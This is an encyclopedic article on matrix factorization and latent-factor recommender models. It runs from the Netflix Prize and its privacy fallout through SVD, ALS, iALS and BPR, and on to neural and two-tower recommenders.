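# Matrix factorization and latent-factor models in recommender systems

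## Rating prediction and the Netflix Prize, up to 2010

A recommender system is software that searches a catalogue too large for anyone to browse and picks the items, such as films, songs, books or news stories, that a particular person is likely to want. Many of these systems use a latent-factor model, which computes a short list of numbers for each user and each item from past ratings or behaviour, then uses the two lists to predict how much the user will like the item. The factors are called "latent" because nobody decides in advance what the numbers stand for. The usual way to compute them, matrix factorization, became standard during the Netflix Prize, a contest in predicting film ratings that the American DVD-rental company Netflix ran from 2006 to 2009.

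### Filling an almost empty table

A ratings matrix has one row per user and one column per item, and each cell holds the user's rating of the item, if there is one. Most cells are blank because no user has seen more than a small fraction of the catalogue. The task is to predict the missing ratings, so that a company can recommend to each user the items with the highest predicted ratings.

One approach is to describe the items and match the descriptions to the user. Koren, Bell and Volinsky call this content filtering in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (2009). Their example is the internet radio service Pandora, where trained analysts score each song on hundreds of musical characteristics. This takes considerable labour, as Pandora had a database of 600,000 songs by 2009 (Bell, Bennett and colleagues, *The Million Dollar Programming Prize*, 2009).

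Collaborative filtering uses only the past behaviour of many users, with no descriptions of the items. The same program can therefore recommend films or groceries, and it can detect qualities that no analyst would think to list. Koren and colleagues consider it generally more accurate than content filtering. Its weakness is the cold-start problem, which is the lack of data on a film that nobody has rated or a user who has rated nothing. Content filtering handles this problem better, since an analyst can score a song by an unknown band on the day it comes out.

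Before the Netflix Prize, the classic form of collaborative filtering was the neighbourhood method. Its user-oriented version finds people whose ratings resemble a given user's and recommends what they liked. If three people share the user's taste, and all three liked *Saving Private Ryan* but only two liked *Dune*, the method ranks *Saving Private Ryan* first and *Dune* second.

The item-oriented version compares films instead. Two films are neighbours if the same people tend to give them similar ratings. To predict Joe's rating of *Saving Private Ryan*, the program finds its neighbours among the films Joe has rated and averages his ratings of them, giving more similar films more weight. If he gave three neighbours 5, 4 and 2 stars, and their similarities to *Saving Private Ryan* are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, the prediction is (0.8 × 5 + 0.6 × 4 + 0.2 × 2) / (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.2), or 4.25 stars.

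By the time of the contest, most practitioners preferred to compare films rather than customers. *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks* (Sill, 2010) explains why from a contestant's point of view. Comparing every pair of Netflix customers in the contest data would have taken some 125 billion calculations, whereas the table of film-to-film correlations fitted easily into a computer's memory. Customers also trust a recommendation more if the company can explain it, and a film they enjoyed, such as *Fight Club*, is a better explanation than a stranger's opinion.

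All these examples use explicit feedback, meaning opinions that users state, such as stars or a thumbs-up. A company can also infer preferences from what people buy, browse or search for. Such implicit feedback is plentiful and requires no effort from the user, but it is harder to interpret, since a purchase may be a gift. It can also fill every cell of the matrix, with a 1 if the user has bought the item and a 0 if not, whereas a missing star rating is unknown.

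### The contest

Netflix's recommender, Cinematch, predicted how many stars, from one to five, a subscriber would give a film. The company's engineers wanted to know whether methods from the research literature would do better. But academic studies had used data sets of a few million ratings. Bell and colleagues, one of whom worked at Netflix, recall that the company's small team would have needed a long time to test these methods at a thousand times that scale. The chief executive, Reed Hastings, suggested a contest. On 2 October 2006 Netflix offered $1 million to whoever could improve on Cinematch's accuracy by 10 percent, with a $50,000 Progress Prize each year until someone did.

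Netflix published 100,480,507 ratings by 480,189 anonymous users of 17,770 films. Only 1.2 percent of the roughly 8.5 billion cells in the full user-by-film matrix held a rating. Feuerverger, He and Khatri (2012) show in *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* that the ratings were very unevenly spread. The average user had rated 209 films, but five users had rated more than 10,000 each and many had rated fewer than five. Almost half of all users had rated *Miss Congeniality*, while the least-rated film had three ratings. Prediction methods therefore had to make use of the long records without overfitting the short ones.

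The measure of accuracy was root-mean-square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and true ratings. A program that is always wrong by exactly one star has an RMSE of 1. Because the differences are squared, one error of two stars counts as much as four errors of one star.

Contestants had to predict a further 2,817,131 ratings, drawn from the most recent in Netflix's records. They saw only the user, the film and the date for each. Netflix had secretly split these ratings at random into a quiz set and a test set of about 1.4 million each. A public leaderboard showed every team's RMSE on the quiz set, but the prizes depended on the test set, so that nobody could win by tuning a program to the leaderboard. Netflix also provided a probe set of similar size and make-up, with public ratings, for teams' private experiments.

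Scores from different sets are not interchangeable. Feuerverger and colleagues list one early combination of methods at 0.9071 on the probe set and 0.8982 on the quiz set, a gap about as wide as the leading teams' progress over the whole of the second year. (Part of the reason is that teams usually retrained on the probe ratings before submitting.) The main scores, from the same compilation, were these:

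| Predictions | RMSE, quiz set | RMSE, test set |
|---|---|---|
| Each film's average rating | 1.0540 | – |
| Cinematch | 0.9514 | 0.9525 |
| Simon Funk, early entry | 0.8914 | – |
| Progress Prize winner, 2007 | 0.8712 | 0.8723 |
| Progress Prize winner, 2008 | 0.8616 | 0.8627 |
| The Ensemble, 2009 | 0.8553 | 0.8567 |
| BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, 2009 | 0.8554 | 0.8567 |

The target was 0.8572 on the test set, which corresponds to 0.8563 on the quiz set.

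"Simon Funk" was the alias of Brandyn Webb, a programmer working alone. According to a press account quoted in *Netflix Weirdness* (Healy, 2008), he suddenly reached fourth place less than a month into the contest, with a result 3.88 percent better than Cinematch's. (The 0.8914 in the table is 6.3 percent better, so it presumably belongs to a later entry.) In December 2006 he explained his method on his blog. He had approximated the ratings matrix by the product of two thin matrices, one holding a few numbers for each user and the other a few for each film, and had fitted those numbers to the known ratings by a simple step-by-step correction. In *Interview with Simon Funk* (Piatetsky-Shapiro, 2007), he said he chose this approach because he already had a simple way to implement it, left over from work on filtering spam, and that he had expected it only to match Netflix's baseline.

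Funk's method used singular value decomposition, an old and standard technique. Healy could hardly believe the press account's claim that Netflix had never thought of trying it, since it seemed the most obvious way to look for structure in such data. Funk contributed a version that took little computation and could handle such a large, sparse matrix, and he published instructions for it. Neighbourhood methods remained competitive at first. In 2007, two members of the later winning team published figures of 0.9174 for a neighbourhood model and 0.9167 for a factor model, practically a tie. Factor models pulled ahead as contestants found they could incorporate more information, such as the dates of ratings. By 2009, Koren and colleagues described them as the most popular and successful methods among the leading teams.

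Yehuda Koren, Robert Bell and Chris Volinsky, who had entered from AT&T Labs under the name BellKor, won the 2007 Progress Prize with an improvement of 8.43 percent, against 8.38 percent for the nearest rival. Their entry was a weighted sum of 107 separate sets of predictions. Bell and colleagues explain that the mixture helped because neighbourhood methods cannot use everything in a long list of ratings, while factor models are bad at spotting strong ties among a few closely related films, such as the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy. Although the contest was about explicit ratings, the team also gained from implicit feedback, using some models that ignored the stars and recorded only which films a person had rated. Someone who has rated a lot of fantasy will probably like *The Lord of the Rings*, even if those ratings were fairly low.

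Descriptions of the films did almost nothing to improve predictions. The rules allowed outside data, but none of the top contestants used any, and Feuerverger and colleagues report that it did not lower the RMSE, except possibly for more exact release dates. They suggest that a data set this large already contains the same information indirectly. This result supports collaborative filtering for films that have ratings, but it does not help with the cold-start problem.

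Progress then slowed sharply. BellKor joined an Austrian team, BigChaos, to take the 2008 Progress Prize at 9.46 percent by its own account (the quiz score in the table works out at 9.44). On 26 June 2009, after a further merger, BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos passed 10 percent, and the rules gave everyone else a month to beat it. Rival teams merged into The Ensemble, a group of about 30 people. Sill, a member, describes its final entry as "a blend of blends of blends of blends", drawn from thousands of models. The Ensemble finished first on the public leaderboard, but both teams scored 0.8567 on the test set, an improvement of 10.06 percent. The unrounded scores were 0.856704 for BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos and 0.856714 for The Ensemble. The rules counted only four decimal places, so the prize went to BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, which had submitted 20 minutes earlier.

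Much more accurate predictions may not have been possible, because people rate inconsistently and this noise puts a lower limit on any method's error. Feuerverger and colleagues think a 10 percent improvement was close to the best attainable on these data.

### What Netflix used

Netflix never put the whole $1 million entry into service. *Big & Personal* (2013), by Xavier Amatriain, then at Netflix, explains the decision. After the first Progress Prize, Netflix received BellKor's source code and looked for the strongest of the 107 components. The two strongest were matrix factorization, with an RMSE of 0.8914 alone, and a restricted Boltzmann machine, with 0.8990. A restricted Boltzmann machine is a two-layer neural network in which a user's ratings determine the probability that each hidden unit switches on. A weighted sum of the two models brought the RMSE down to about 0.88. According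 to Murray's lecture notes on the contest (2018), averaging helped because the two kinds of model made different mistakes, some of which cancelled out.

Netflix put both into production. Its engineers first had to adapt them to handle more than 5 billion ratings instead of 100 million, and to handle new ratings as members added them. Both were still part of the recommendation engine in 2013.

Amatriain does not say which held-out set these scores refer to, but 0.8914 is also Funk's score on the quiz set. If they are quiz scores, two models produced most of the reduction in error, and the rest of the blend of 107 lowered it by only about 0.009 more. Netflix also tested some of the newer methods from the 2009 entry and concluded that the extra accuracy did not seem to justify the engineering effort. By then it had also begun to shift its focus away from predicting star ratings. Before the contest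 ended, Bell and colleagues had reached much the same practical conclusion, that a few well-chosen models are enough for an excellent system, even though a great many help to win a competition.

### The data release and its consequences

Netflix had replaced its subscribers' names with numbers and told contestants that the data contained no customer information that needed to stay private. The company argued that even people who knew all their own ratings probably could not reliably find their own records, because it had released only a small sample and altered some entries.

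Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, showed that this was wrong. Their attacker knows a few films that a subscriber has rated and roughly when, perhaps from a conversation at work. A program scores every record in the data by how well it fits this knowledge, giving rarely rated films more weight than popular ones. It declares a match only if the best score exceeds the second best by more than 1.5 standard deviations of the scores. This condition reduces the risk of a false match when the target is not in the sample. When the researchers deleted the target's record and reran the program, it usually reported, correctly, that there was no match.

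The program needed very little information to single out a subscriber's record. With eight ratings, two of which could be completely wrong, and dates accurate to within 14 days, it could single out 99 percent of the records. With just two ratings and dates accurate to within three days, it could single out 68 percent. Without any dates, six correct ratings out of eight were enough to identify 84 percent of subscribers, if the films were outside the 500 most rated. The sparsity that makes ratings hard to predict also makes records easy to recognize, because most subscribers had nobody else in the data who resembled them closely. The alterations to the data offered little protection. The researchers found the records of two acquaintances and compared them with the originals; at most 1 of 306 ratings had changed in one case, and 5 of 229 in the other.

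These percentages come from simulations in which the attacker's knowledge was itself drawn from the Netflix data. In a much smaller test with real outside information, Narayanan and Shmatikov took the public ratings of a few dozen Internet Movie Database users and found strong matches for two of them, 28 and 15 standard deviations ahead of the next candidate. They could not confirm the matches and called the exercise a proof of concept. One of the matched records included opinions on political, religious and gay-themed films that the person had not made public.

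Netflix nevertheless announced a second contest in August 2009, with data that would include subscribers' ages, genders and ZIP codes. The legal scholar Paul Ohm warned in Princeton CITP's *Netflix's Impending (But Still Avoidable) Multi-Million Dollar Privacy Blunder* that the plan could cost the company millions of dollars in fines and damages. In October, staff of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, also raised concerns with Netflix, according to a letter from the agency (Mithal, 2010). In December, four Netflix users brought a class action over the first data release. The suit relied on a federal law that bars video-rental firms from disclosing what their customers watch, according to the Associated Press' *Privacy issues nix Netflix movie-picking contest* (2010).

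On 12 March 2010 Netflix cancelled the second contest. Its chief product officer, Neil Hunt, said that the company had settled the suit and reached an understanding with the Commission. Digital Media Wire quotes him as adding that both limited how Netflix would use its data in future research. Because the suit was settled, no court ruled on whether the release had been lawful. On 15 March Narayanan and Shmatikov replied in an open letter to Netflix that they regretted the cancellation. They wrote that they had published their first draft two weeks after the original release and had assumed that any second release would have better safeguards, such as including only customers who had opted in.

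## How the factor model works, as developed from 2006 to 2009

Funk's method was one formula and a C program to fit it, which Murray describes as short and simple. Over the rest of the contest, other teams added terms to the formula one at a time, and the 2009 article by Koren and colleagues presents them in roughly the order they were added.

### The score and the error

The model gives each film i a vector qᵢ and each user u a vector pᵤ, both with the same number of entries, typically 20 to 100. Each position in the vectors is one factor. The film's entry measures how much of some quality the film has, and the user's entry measures how much the user likes that quality. Either can be negative. The prediction is the dot product of the two vectors:

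predicted rating = qᵢ · pᵤ

Funk explained this to Piatetsky-Shapiro with the example of action. Multiply the amount of action in a film by the user's liking for action, and the result is an estimate based on action alone. Do the same for every other factor and add up the results. (Action is only an illustration, since real factors come without labels.)

With 50 factors, the model uses about 25 million numbers to represent the Netflix table of 8.5 billion cells. That is far too few to store a separate rating for each cell, so the fit has to rely on patterns that many users and films share.

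The textbook form of singular value decomposition (SVD) splits a complete matrix into pairs of vectors, in order of importance. Keeping the first 50 pairs gives the 50-factor approximation with the smallest total squared error. But this form of SVD needs a value in every cell, and most cells in the Netflix matrix are blank. Some earlier systems filled the blanks with estimates. On the Netflix data, this would mean about 84 estimates for every real rating, so the decomposition would mostly reproduce the estimates.

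The alternative is to count errors only where a rating exists, but this invites overfitting. If a user has rated five films and the model has 50 factors, infinitely many user vectors can reproduce those five ratings exactly, and most of them give absurd predictions for other films. The model therefore includes a penalty on large entries (regularization). Training looks for the vectors that minimize

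Σ [ (rᵤᵢ − qᵢ · pᵤ)² + λ(|qᵢ|² + |pᵤ|²) ]

where the sum runs over the known ratings rᵤᵢ only, and |qᵢ|² is the sum of the squared entries of qᵢ. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty, and contestants chose it by testing different values on ratings they had held back. They went on calling the method "SVD", although it is no longer the textbook decomposition.

### Two ways to train it

Funk used stochastic gradient descent. The program starts with small random vectors, takes one known rating, computes the error e = rᵤᵢ − qᵢ · pᵤ, and moves both vectors a little in the direction that reduces it:

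qᵢ ← qᵢ + γ(e pᵤ − λqᵢ)

pᵤ ← pᵤ + γ(e qᵢ − λpᵤ)

The learning rate γ controls the size of the step. The program makes these updates for every rating in the data, then repeats the whole pass until the predictions stop improving. The rules above update all the factors together, whereas Funk trained one factor at a time, fitting each to the errors that the previous ones had left, so that the first took what he called the "biggest bite".

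Alternating least squares takes a different route. The total error is hard to minimize directly because both sets of vectors are unknown and the formula multiplies them together. If the program holds all the user vectors fixed, however, finding the best film vectors is an ordinary regression problem with an exact solution. It then fixes the film vectors, solves for the users, and repeats. No step can increase the total. With a single factor and no penalty, each film's number is simply

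Σ (user's number × rating) / Σ (user's number)²

summed over the people who rated the film. Feuerverger and colleagues report that several dozen rounds are usually enough.

Koren and colleagues consider gradient descent generally easier and faster than alternating least squares. They prefer alternating least squares when many processors are available, since each film's regression is independent of the others. They also prefer it for implicit feedback, where every cell has a value and visiting the cells one by one would take too long.

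Neither method guarantees the best solution, because the problem has many local minima. Feuerverger and colleagues started from different random values and seldom got a really poor fit, though the results varied slightly. Averaging several fits could work better than using one fit with more factors.

The two methods also tend to apply different penalties. Gradient descent shrinks a user's vector every time it visits one of that user's ratings, so it applies the penalty 200 times to a user with 200 ratings. Plain alternating least squares applies it once per vector. Rendle, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Performance of iALS on Item Recommendation Benchmarks*, note that the heavier penalty on frequent users and items seems to improve rating prediction. They find this surprising because, in the probabilistic interpretation, the penalty expresses a belief held before seeing the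 data and should not depend on how much data there is. Feuerverger and colleagues also argue that the heavier penalty is not optimal in theory.

### Biases, and one step of training

Much of the variation in ratings has nothing to do with the match between a user and a film. Some people are generous and some films are widely liked. The next version of the model therefore starts from the average rating μ, adds a bias for the film and one for the user, and leaves only the remainder to the factors:

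predicted rating = μ + bᵢ + bᵤ + qᵢ · pᵤ

Koren and colleagues use the example of predicting Joe's rating of *Titanic*. The average rating is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* tends to get 0.5 stars more than the average film, and Joe gives 0.3 stars less than the average viewer. The biases alone predict 3.7 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 3.9 stars.

Suppose there are two factors, with q = (1.0, −0.5) for *Titanic* and p = (0.4, 0.2) for Joe. The dot product is 1.0 × 0.4 + (−0.5) × 0.2 = 0.3, which raises the prediction to 4.2. Joe in fact gives the film 5 stars, so the error is 0.8. With a learning rate of 0.1, a penalty of 0.02 and the biases held fixed, one step of gradient descent gives:

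| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Film vector q | (1.0, −0.5) | (1.03, −0.483) |
| User vector p | (0.4, 0.2) | (0.479, 0.160) |
| Prediction | 4.2 | 4.32 |

Joe liked *Titanic* more than the model predicted, but his second number falls because the film has a negative value on that factor. The step closes only about a seventh of the gap between his predicted and actual ratings. Steps are even smaller in practice. Koren and Bell used a learning rate of 0.005 on the Netflix data in *Advances in Collaborative Filtering*. A large step would make the model fit Joe's rating of *Titanic* better but fit other people's ratings worse.

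Biases need a penalty too. A simple way to estimate a film's bias is to add up the differences between its ratings and the average, then divide by the number of ratings plus a constant, which pulls the bias toward zero when there are few ratings. Koren and Bell give 25 as a typical constant for Netflix. With that value, a film with three ratings that are all one star above average gets a bias of 3/28, or about 0.11. With 5,000 such ratings it would get 0.995.

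### Implicit feedback and changes over time

SVD++ brings into the factor model the implicit feedback that BellKor used, the record of which films a person has rated. Each film j gets a second vector yⱼ, and the user vector becomes

pᵤ + (Σ yⱼ) / √n

where the sum covers the n films that the user has rated. Dividing by √n keeps the sum on a similar scale for light and heavy raters. The extra vectors add less than 4 percent to the size of the model, because there are so many fewer films than users. The same device can represent a user's age group or ZIP code, with one vector for each attribute, which helps when somebody has rated very little.

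The next model, timeSVD++, lets biases and tastes change over time. Films go in and out of fashion slowly, so Koren and Bell divided the data into 30 periods of about ten weeks and gave each film a separate adjustment for each period. Users are less steady, so their biases and factors each have a fixed part, a gradual drift and an adjustment for each day on which they rated something. A user's ratings from one day tend to cluster around one value, perhaps because of the user's mood or because another member of the household is using the account.

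These are Koren and Bell's scores on the contest's quiz set:

| Factors | SVD with biases | SVD++ | timeSVD++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9140 | 0.9131 | 0.8971 |
| 20 | 0.9074 | 0.9032 | 0.8891 |
| 50 | 0.9046 | 0.8952 | 0.8824 |
| 100 | 0.9025 | 0.8924 | 0.8805 |
| 200 | 0.9009 | 0.8911 | 0.8799 |

With 50 factors, adding implicit feedback lowers the RMSE by 0.0094, and adding the time terms lowers it by a further 0.0128. With only 10 factors, implicit feedback hardly helps, but the time terms have their largest effect, lowering the RMSE by 0.0160.

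Comparing the models at equal dimension favors timeSVD++, which is much larger. Users rated on 40 days on average, so at 200 factors the daily tastes alone require some 3.8 billion numbers, or 38 per rating. Even with 10 factors, timeSVD++ is larger than the basic model with 200. But size does not explain the whole gain. Koren (2009), in *The BellKor Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize*, also describes a smaller version that keeps daily biases but drops daily tastes. With 20 factors it scored 0.8914, almost the same as SVD++ with 200, and by a rough count it needs little more than half as many numbers as that model.

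Daily adjustments improve predictions even though many of the ratings to be predicted fall on days for which the program has no other data, and the adjustments for those days are zero. According to Koren, the adjustments help by cleaning the training data. If a user was unusually generous one evening, the adjustment for that day absorbs the excess, so the lasting part of the user's vector is more accurate.

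A lower RMSE does not necessarily mean better recommendations. The team Pragmatic Theory, which later merged with BellKor, had noticed that the number of ratings a user gave in a day helps predict those ratings. When Koren let each film's bias depend on this number, in a model with biases but no factors, the RMSE fell from 0.9555 to 0.9278, well below Cinematch's 0.9514. Yet such a model cannot personalize recommendations, because it contains no interaction between a user's taste and a film's qualities.

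Koren suspects that people who rate many films at once are often recalling films they saw long ago, some remembered mainly as favourites and others mainly as bad examples. If so, the improvement reflects which films come to mind. Most of the improvement disappeared once he added the factors. The best of his individual factor models, which had 2,000 factors, reached 0.8762.

### Learning from behaviour alone

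All these models need star ratings. *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* (Hu, Koren and Volinsky, 2008) adapted the method to a television service that had none. The data showed only which of about 17,000 programmes some 300,000 set-top boxes had been tuned to over four weeks. Such data contain no dislikes. A viewer may have skipped a programme because it looked dull, because something else was on, or because they didn't know it existed. Ignoring the empty cells, as the ratings model does, would leave only positive examples, and a model that predicted 1 for everything would fit them perfectly.

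Their method, now usually called iALS, separates preference from confidence. The preference wᵤᵢ is 1 if the user has watched the programme and 0 if not. The confidence cᵤᵢ is 1 + αrᵤᵢ, where rᵤᵢ is the number of times the user has watched it. With α = 40, which worked well in their experiments, one full viewing has a confidence of 41 and an unwatched programme has a confidence of 1. (For the television data they used a logarithmic version, since some counts ran into the hundreds.) Training minimizes

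Σ cᵤᵢ(wᵤᵢ − qᵢ · pᵤ)² + λ(Σ|qᵢ|² + Σ|pᵤ|²)

where the first sum now covers every pair of user and programme, watched or not. An unwatched programme thus counts as a weak negative.

That sum has about 5 billion terms, but the program does not have to compute them one by one. To solve for one user by least squares, it needs the sum of cᵤᵢqᵢqᵢᵀ over all programmes, where qᵢqᵢᵀ is the square table of products of every entry of qᵢ with every other. This sum splits into two parts:

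Σ qᵢqᵢᵀ over all programmes + Σ (cᵤᵢ − 1)qᵢqᵢᵀ over watched programmes

The first part is the same for every user, so the program computes it once per round and reuses it. The second part includes only the programmes this user watched, because every other programme has a confidence of 1, which makes its term zero. The average user in these data had watched about 107 programmes, so solving for that user takes about 107 corrections to the shared table instead of 17,000 terms. The same method works when solving for the programmes. The running time therefore depends on the number of viewings, users and programmes, not on the number of empty cells, but it grows steeply with the number of factors.

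Hu and colleagues tested the method on the following week's viewing, leaving out programmes that the user had already watched. For each user, they ranked all programmes and recorded how far down the list the programmes watched that week appeared. The top of the list was 0 percent, and guessing would give 50 percent. Ranking by popularity gave 16.46 percent, a neighbourhood method 10.74 percent, and the factor model, with 200 factors, 8.35 percent.

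Most of the advantage over the neighbourhood method came from the confidence weights. With 100 factors the full model scored 8.56 percent, but a version that gave every cell equal weight scored 10.49 percent, hardly better than the neighbourhood method. A version that predicted the raw viewing counts scored 13.40 percent. Hu and colleagues point out that the test measures how well a model predicts what people will watch anyway, whereas a recommender is supposed to help them find things they would otherwise have missed.

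The method can also explain each recommendation, which neighbourhood methods could do but factor models seemed unable to. The least-squares solution allows a user's score for a programme to be rewritten as a sum with one term for each programme already watched, and the largest terms serve as the explanation. For one viewer, *Spider-Man* was recommended mainly because of the *Batman* and *Superman* series and other cartoons, though the five largest terms accounted for only 40 percent of the score.

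### What the factors mean

Koren and colleagues introduce the factors with an imaginary map of films. One axis runs from films aimed at women to films aimed at men, the other from serious to escapist. Users have positions on the same map, and the dot product of a user's position and a film's position predicts how far the user's rating will be above or below the film's average. Gus, a fictitious viewer, should love *Dumb and Dumber*, hate *The Color Purple* and find *Braveheart* about average.

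"Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems" then plots the first two factors from the real Netflix data, and the result looks surprisingly similar to the paper's simplified illustration. The first axis runs from lowbrow comedies and horror films for a male or adolescent audience, such as *Freddy vs. Jason*, to more serious films with strong female leads, such as *Sophie's Choice*. The second runs from quirky independent films like *Punch-Drunk Love* to formulaic ones like *Armageddon*. *The Wizard of Oz* is in the middle of the plot.

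The axes the program learns are partly a matter of convention, so they are not necessarily the dimensions of taste. Rotating all the user and film vectors by the same angle leaves every prediction unchanged. For example, before the training step, the vectors for *Titanic* and Joe were (1.0, −0.5) and (0.4, 0.2). A rotation by 45 degrees turns them into about (1.06, 0.35) and (0.14, 0.42), and their dot product is still 0.3. Their lengths also stay the same, so the penalty does not change. Each new axis is a mixture of the two old ones, and both pairs fit the ratings equally well.

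Ordering the factors by importance, as in the plot, picks out one rotation. The resulting axes are useful for plotting films, but they are not necessarily the real components of taste. The distances and angles between films are a safer guide because rotation doesn't change them, though they do depend on how many factors are included. For example, *Annie Hall* and *Citizen Kane* are close together in the plot, but the third factor separates them.

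Engineers often find similar items by comparing the angles between their vectors. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors after scaling each to length 1, so it depends only on the angle between them. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus show in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (2024) that cosine similarity can be meaningless even when the model's predictions are sound.

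Rescaling a factor can change the cosine similarity between two films without changing any prediction. For example, films with the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0. If we multiply the first entry of every film vector by 10 and divide the first entry of every user vector by 10, all predictions stay the same, but the two film vectors become (10, 1) and (10, −1), which have a similarity of 0.98.

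The penalty determines whether training permits such stretching. Some models penalize only the product of the two matrices, which stretching does not change, so every stretched version is an equally good solution and the similarities are arbitrary. In an extreme case, with as many factors as items, Steck and colleagues could choose a solution in which no item had any similarity to any other. The 2009 model penalizes user and film vectors separately, which rules out arbitrary stretching. Steck and colleagues show that, for a matrix with no missing cells, the solution is then unique except for rotations, which do not change the similarities. They leave open whether these similarities are the best measure of how alike two items are.

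One remedy they suggest is to train the model on cosine similarity from the start. Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, likewise recommends fixing the length of every item vector at 1 during training, because scaling the vectors afterward does not undo a stretch that has already changed the angles between them.

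## From factor models to neural and generative recommenders, 2009 to 2026

After 2009, engineers replaced most parts of the factor model: the star ratings it predicted, the squared error it minimized and the tables that stored its vectors. They kept the dot product, which most large recommenders still use somewhere.

### Training on order instead of ratings

A recommender has to put items in order, and a good prediction of stars is only an indirect way to do that. Bayesian Personalized Ranking, which Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues introduced in *BPR* (2009), trains the factor model on order itself. It uses implicit feedback. The program picks a user u, an item i that the user has chosen and an item j that the user has not, and assumes that the user prefers i to j. Training maximizes

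Σ ln σ(qᵢ · pᵤ − qⱼ · pᵤ)

minus the usual penalty on large entries. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the gap between two scores into a probability. If the scores are 1.2 and 0.7, the gap is 0.5 and the model gives the assumed order a probability of 62 percent. A step of gradient descent then moves the user vector toward qᵢ and away from qⱼ, in proportion to the remaining 38 percent, so pairs that are already far apart in the right order hardly change anything. There are too many such triples to visit them all, so the program samples them at random.

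A user's bias cancels out of this formula because it is the same in both scores. Joe's habit of rating 0.3 stars below average matters for predicting his ratings but not for choosing his next film. As with iALS, the weakness is that the user may never have come across j.

### Word vectors as a factorization

Meanwhile, researchers in language processing had developed much the same model in a different way. Google's word2vec (2013) learns a vector for every word from running text. Its best-known version, skip-gram with negative sampling, takes a word w and a word c that occurs near it and raises the dot product of their vectors. It then draws k random words and lowers their dot products with w.

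The method looks like a small neural network, and no matrix appears in it. But Levy and Goldberg proved in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (2014) that, if the vectors have enough dimensions, the best solution is

w · c = log [ #(w,c) × |D| / (#(w) × #(c)) ] − log k

Here #(w,c) is the number of times the two words occur together, #(w) and #(c) are their separate counts, and |D| is the number of word pairs in the text. The first term, pointwise mutual information, measures how much more often the pair occurs than it would by chance. With k = 5, a pair that occurs ten times as often as chance has a dot product of log 10 − log 5, or about 0.69.

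The proof is short. Write x for the dot product w · c. The part of the training objective that depends on this pair is

#(w,c) log σ(x) + k × (#(w) × #(c) / |D|) × log σ(−x)

and setting its derivative to zero gives the formula. Skip-gram therefore factorizes a table with one row per word and one column per context word. With the usual few hundred dimensions it cannot match every cell, and it fits the frequent pairs more closely. Levy and Goldberg also factorized a version of the table directly, by singular value decomposition. The resulting vectors did at least as well as word2vec's on tests of word similarity, but worse on analogies.

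The same program produces item vectors when trained on shopping baskets or viewing histories instead of sentences. Training of this kind is a form of matrix factorization.

### Two towers

The 2009 model stores a vector for each user and item it was trained on, so it has none for a new user or item, and each extra kind of information needs its own hand-made term. A two-tower model instead computes the vectors with two neural networks. The user tower takes what the company knows about the user and the moment, such as recent views, country, device and time of day, and outputs a vector of, for example, 256 numbers. The item tower does the same for an item's title, category, age and other features. The score is the dot product of the two vectors, and training adjusts both networks so that items people chose score higher than other items.

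Because the towers interact only through the dot product, the company can do most of the computation in advance. It runs every item through the item tower and stores the vectors in an index. When a user opens the app, the user tower runs once, and a search program looks for the item vectors with the largest dot products. To avoid checking every item, the program can, for example, search only the most promising clusters of item vectors, which were grouped beforehand. This search may miss a few of the best items, but it takes milliseconds even with millions of items.

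Matrix factorization is the special case in which each tower receives only an ID and looks up the matching row in a table. *Curse of "Low" Dimensionality in Recommender Systems* (Ohsaka and Togashi, 2023) therefore treats it as the simplest member of the family.

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) describes a system partway between factor models and later neural recommenders. To represent the user, a network averaged the vectors of recently watched videos and recent search terms, added features such as location and age, and passed the result through several layers. Each video still had one learned vector, stored in a lookup table. A nearest-neighbour search retrieved hundreds of candidates from millions of videos, and a second network used many more features to rank them. The system replaced one based on matrix factorization, and its first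 versions were shallow networks that imitated factorization.

### The dispute over the dot product

In *Neural Collaborative Filtering* (2017), He, Liao and colleagues proposed using neural networks to compare the user and item vectors as well as to compute them. They joined the two vectors end to end and fed them to a multilayer perceptron, a basic kind of neural network, which output the score. A large enough network of this kind can approximate any continuous function, so it seemed that it should do at least as well as a dot product. They reported that it did better, and that combining the two did better still. Their method became a standard point of comparison.

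In *Neural Collaborative Filtering vs. Matrix Factorization Revisited* (2020), Rendle, Krichene and colleagues reran the experiment with the same data and evaluation code. Steffen Rendle, by then at Google, was also the first author of the 2009 ranking paper. The data came from the film site MovieLens (about 6,000 users and 3,700 films) and the image-sharing site Pinterest (about 55,000 users and 9,900 items). For each user, the test hides the last item and mixes it with 100 random ones. The model ranks all 101 and scores a hit if the hidden item is in the top ten. The researchers trained the matrix factorization model with the same type of loss and the same negative sampling as the neural one, but chose its settings carefully.

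| Method | Hit rate, MovieLens | Hit rate, Pinterest |
|---|---|---|
| Most popular items | 0.4535 | 0.2740 |
| Neural network combined with dot product | 0.7093 | 0.8777 |
| Tuned dot product | 0.7294 | 0.8895 |

The neural scores in the table come from a later re-evaluation by another group. He and colleagues themselves reported 0.730 for MovieLens, level with the tuned dot product, but they had picked the training round that did best on the test data, which inflates the score. The dot product beat the pure neural network at every vector size, on both data sets and both measures.

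Part of the explanation is that the original comparison, in "Neural Collaborative Filtering", used a form of factorization that multiplied each factor by an extra learned weight and left those weights out of the penalty. Training could then avoid the penalty by shrinking the vectors and enlarging the weights, without changing any prediction.

The other part is that multiplication is hard for such a network to learn. Rendle and colleagues generated artificial ratings from known dot products, with noise and spread matched to the Netflix Prize, and trained networks to reproduce them. With 128 dimensions and 128,000 users, the network's RMSE was still more than 0.02 above that of the dot product. For comparison, the leading teams improved RMSE by less than 0.01 between the Progress Prizes of 2007 and 2008. Using a neural network for the comparison also rules out the fast search described above,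 since no similar shortcut was known for it. These objections apply only to the comparison, not to the use of neural networks in the towers.

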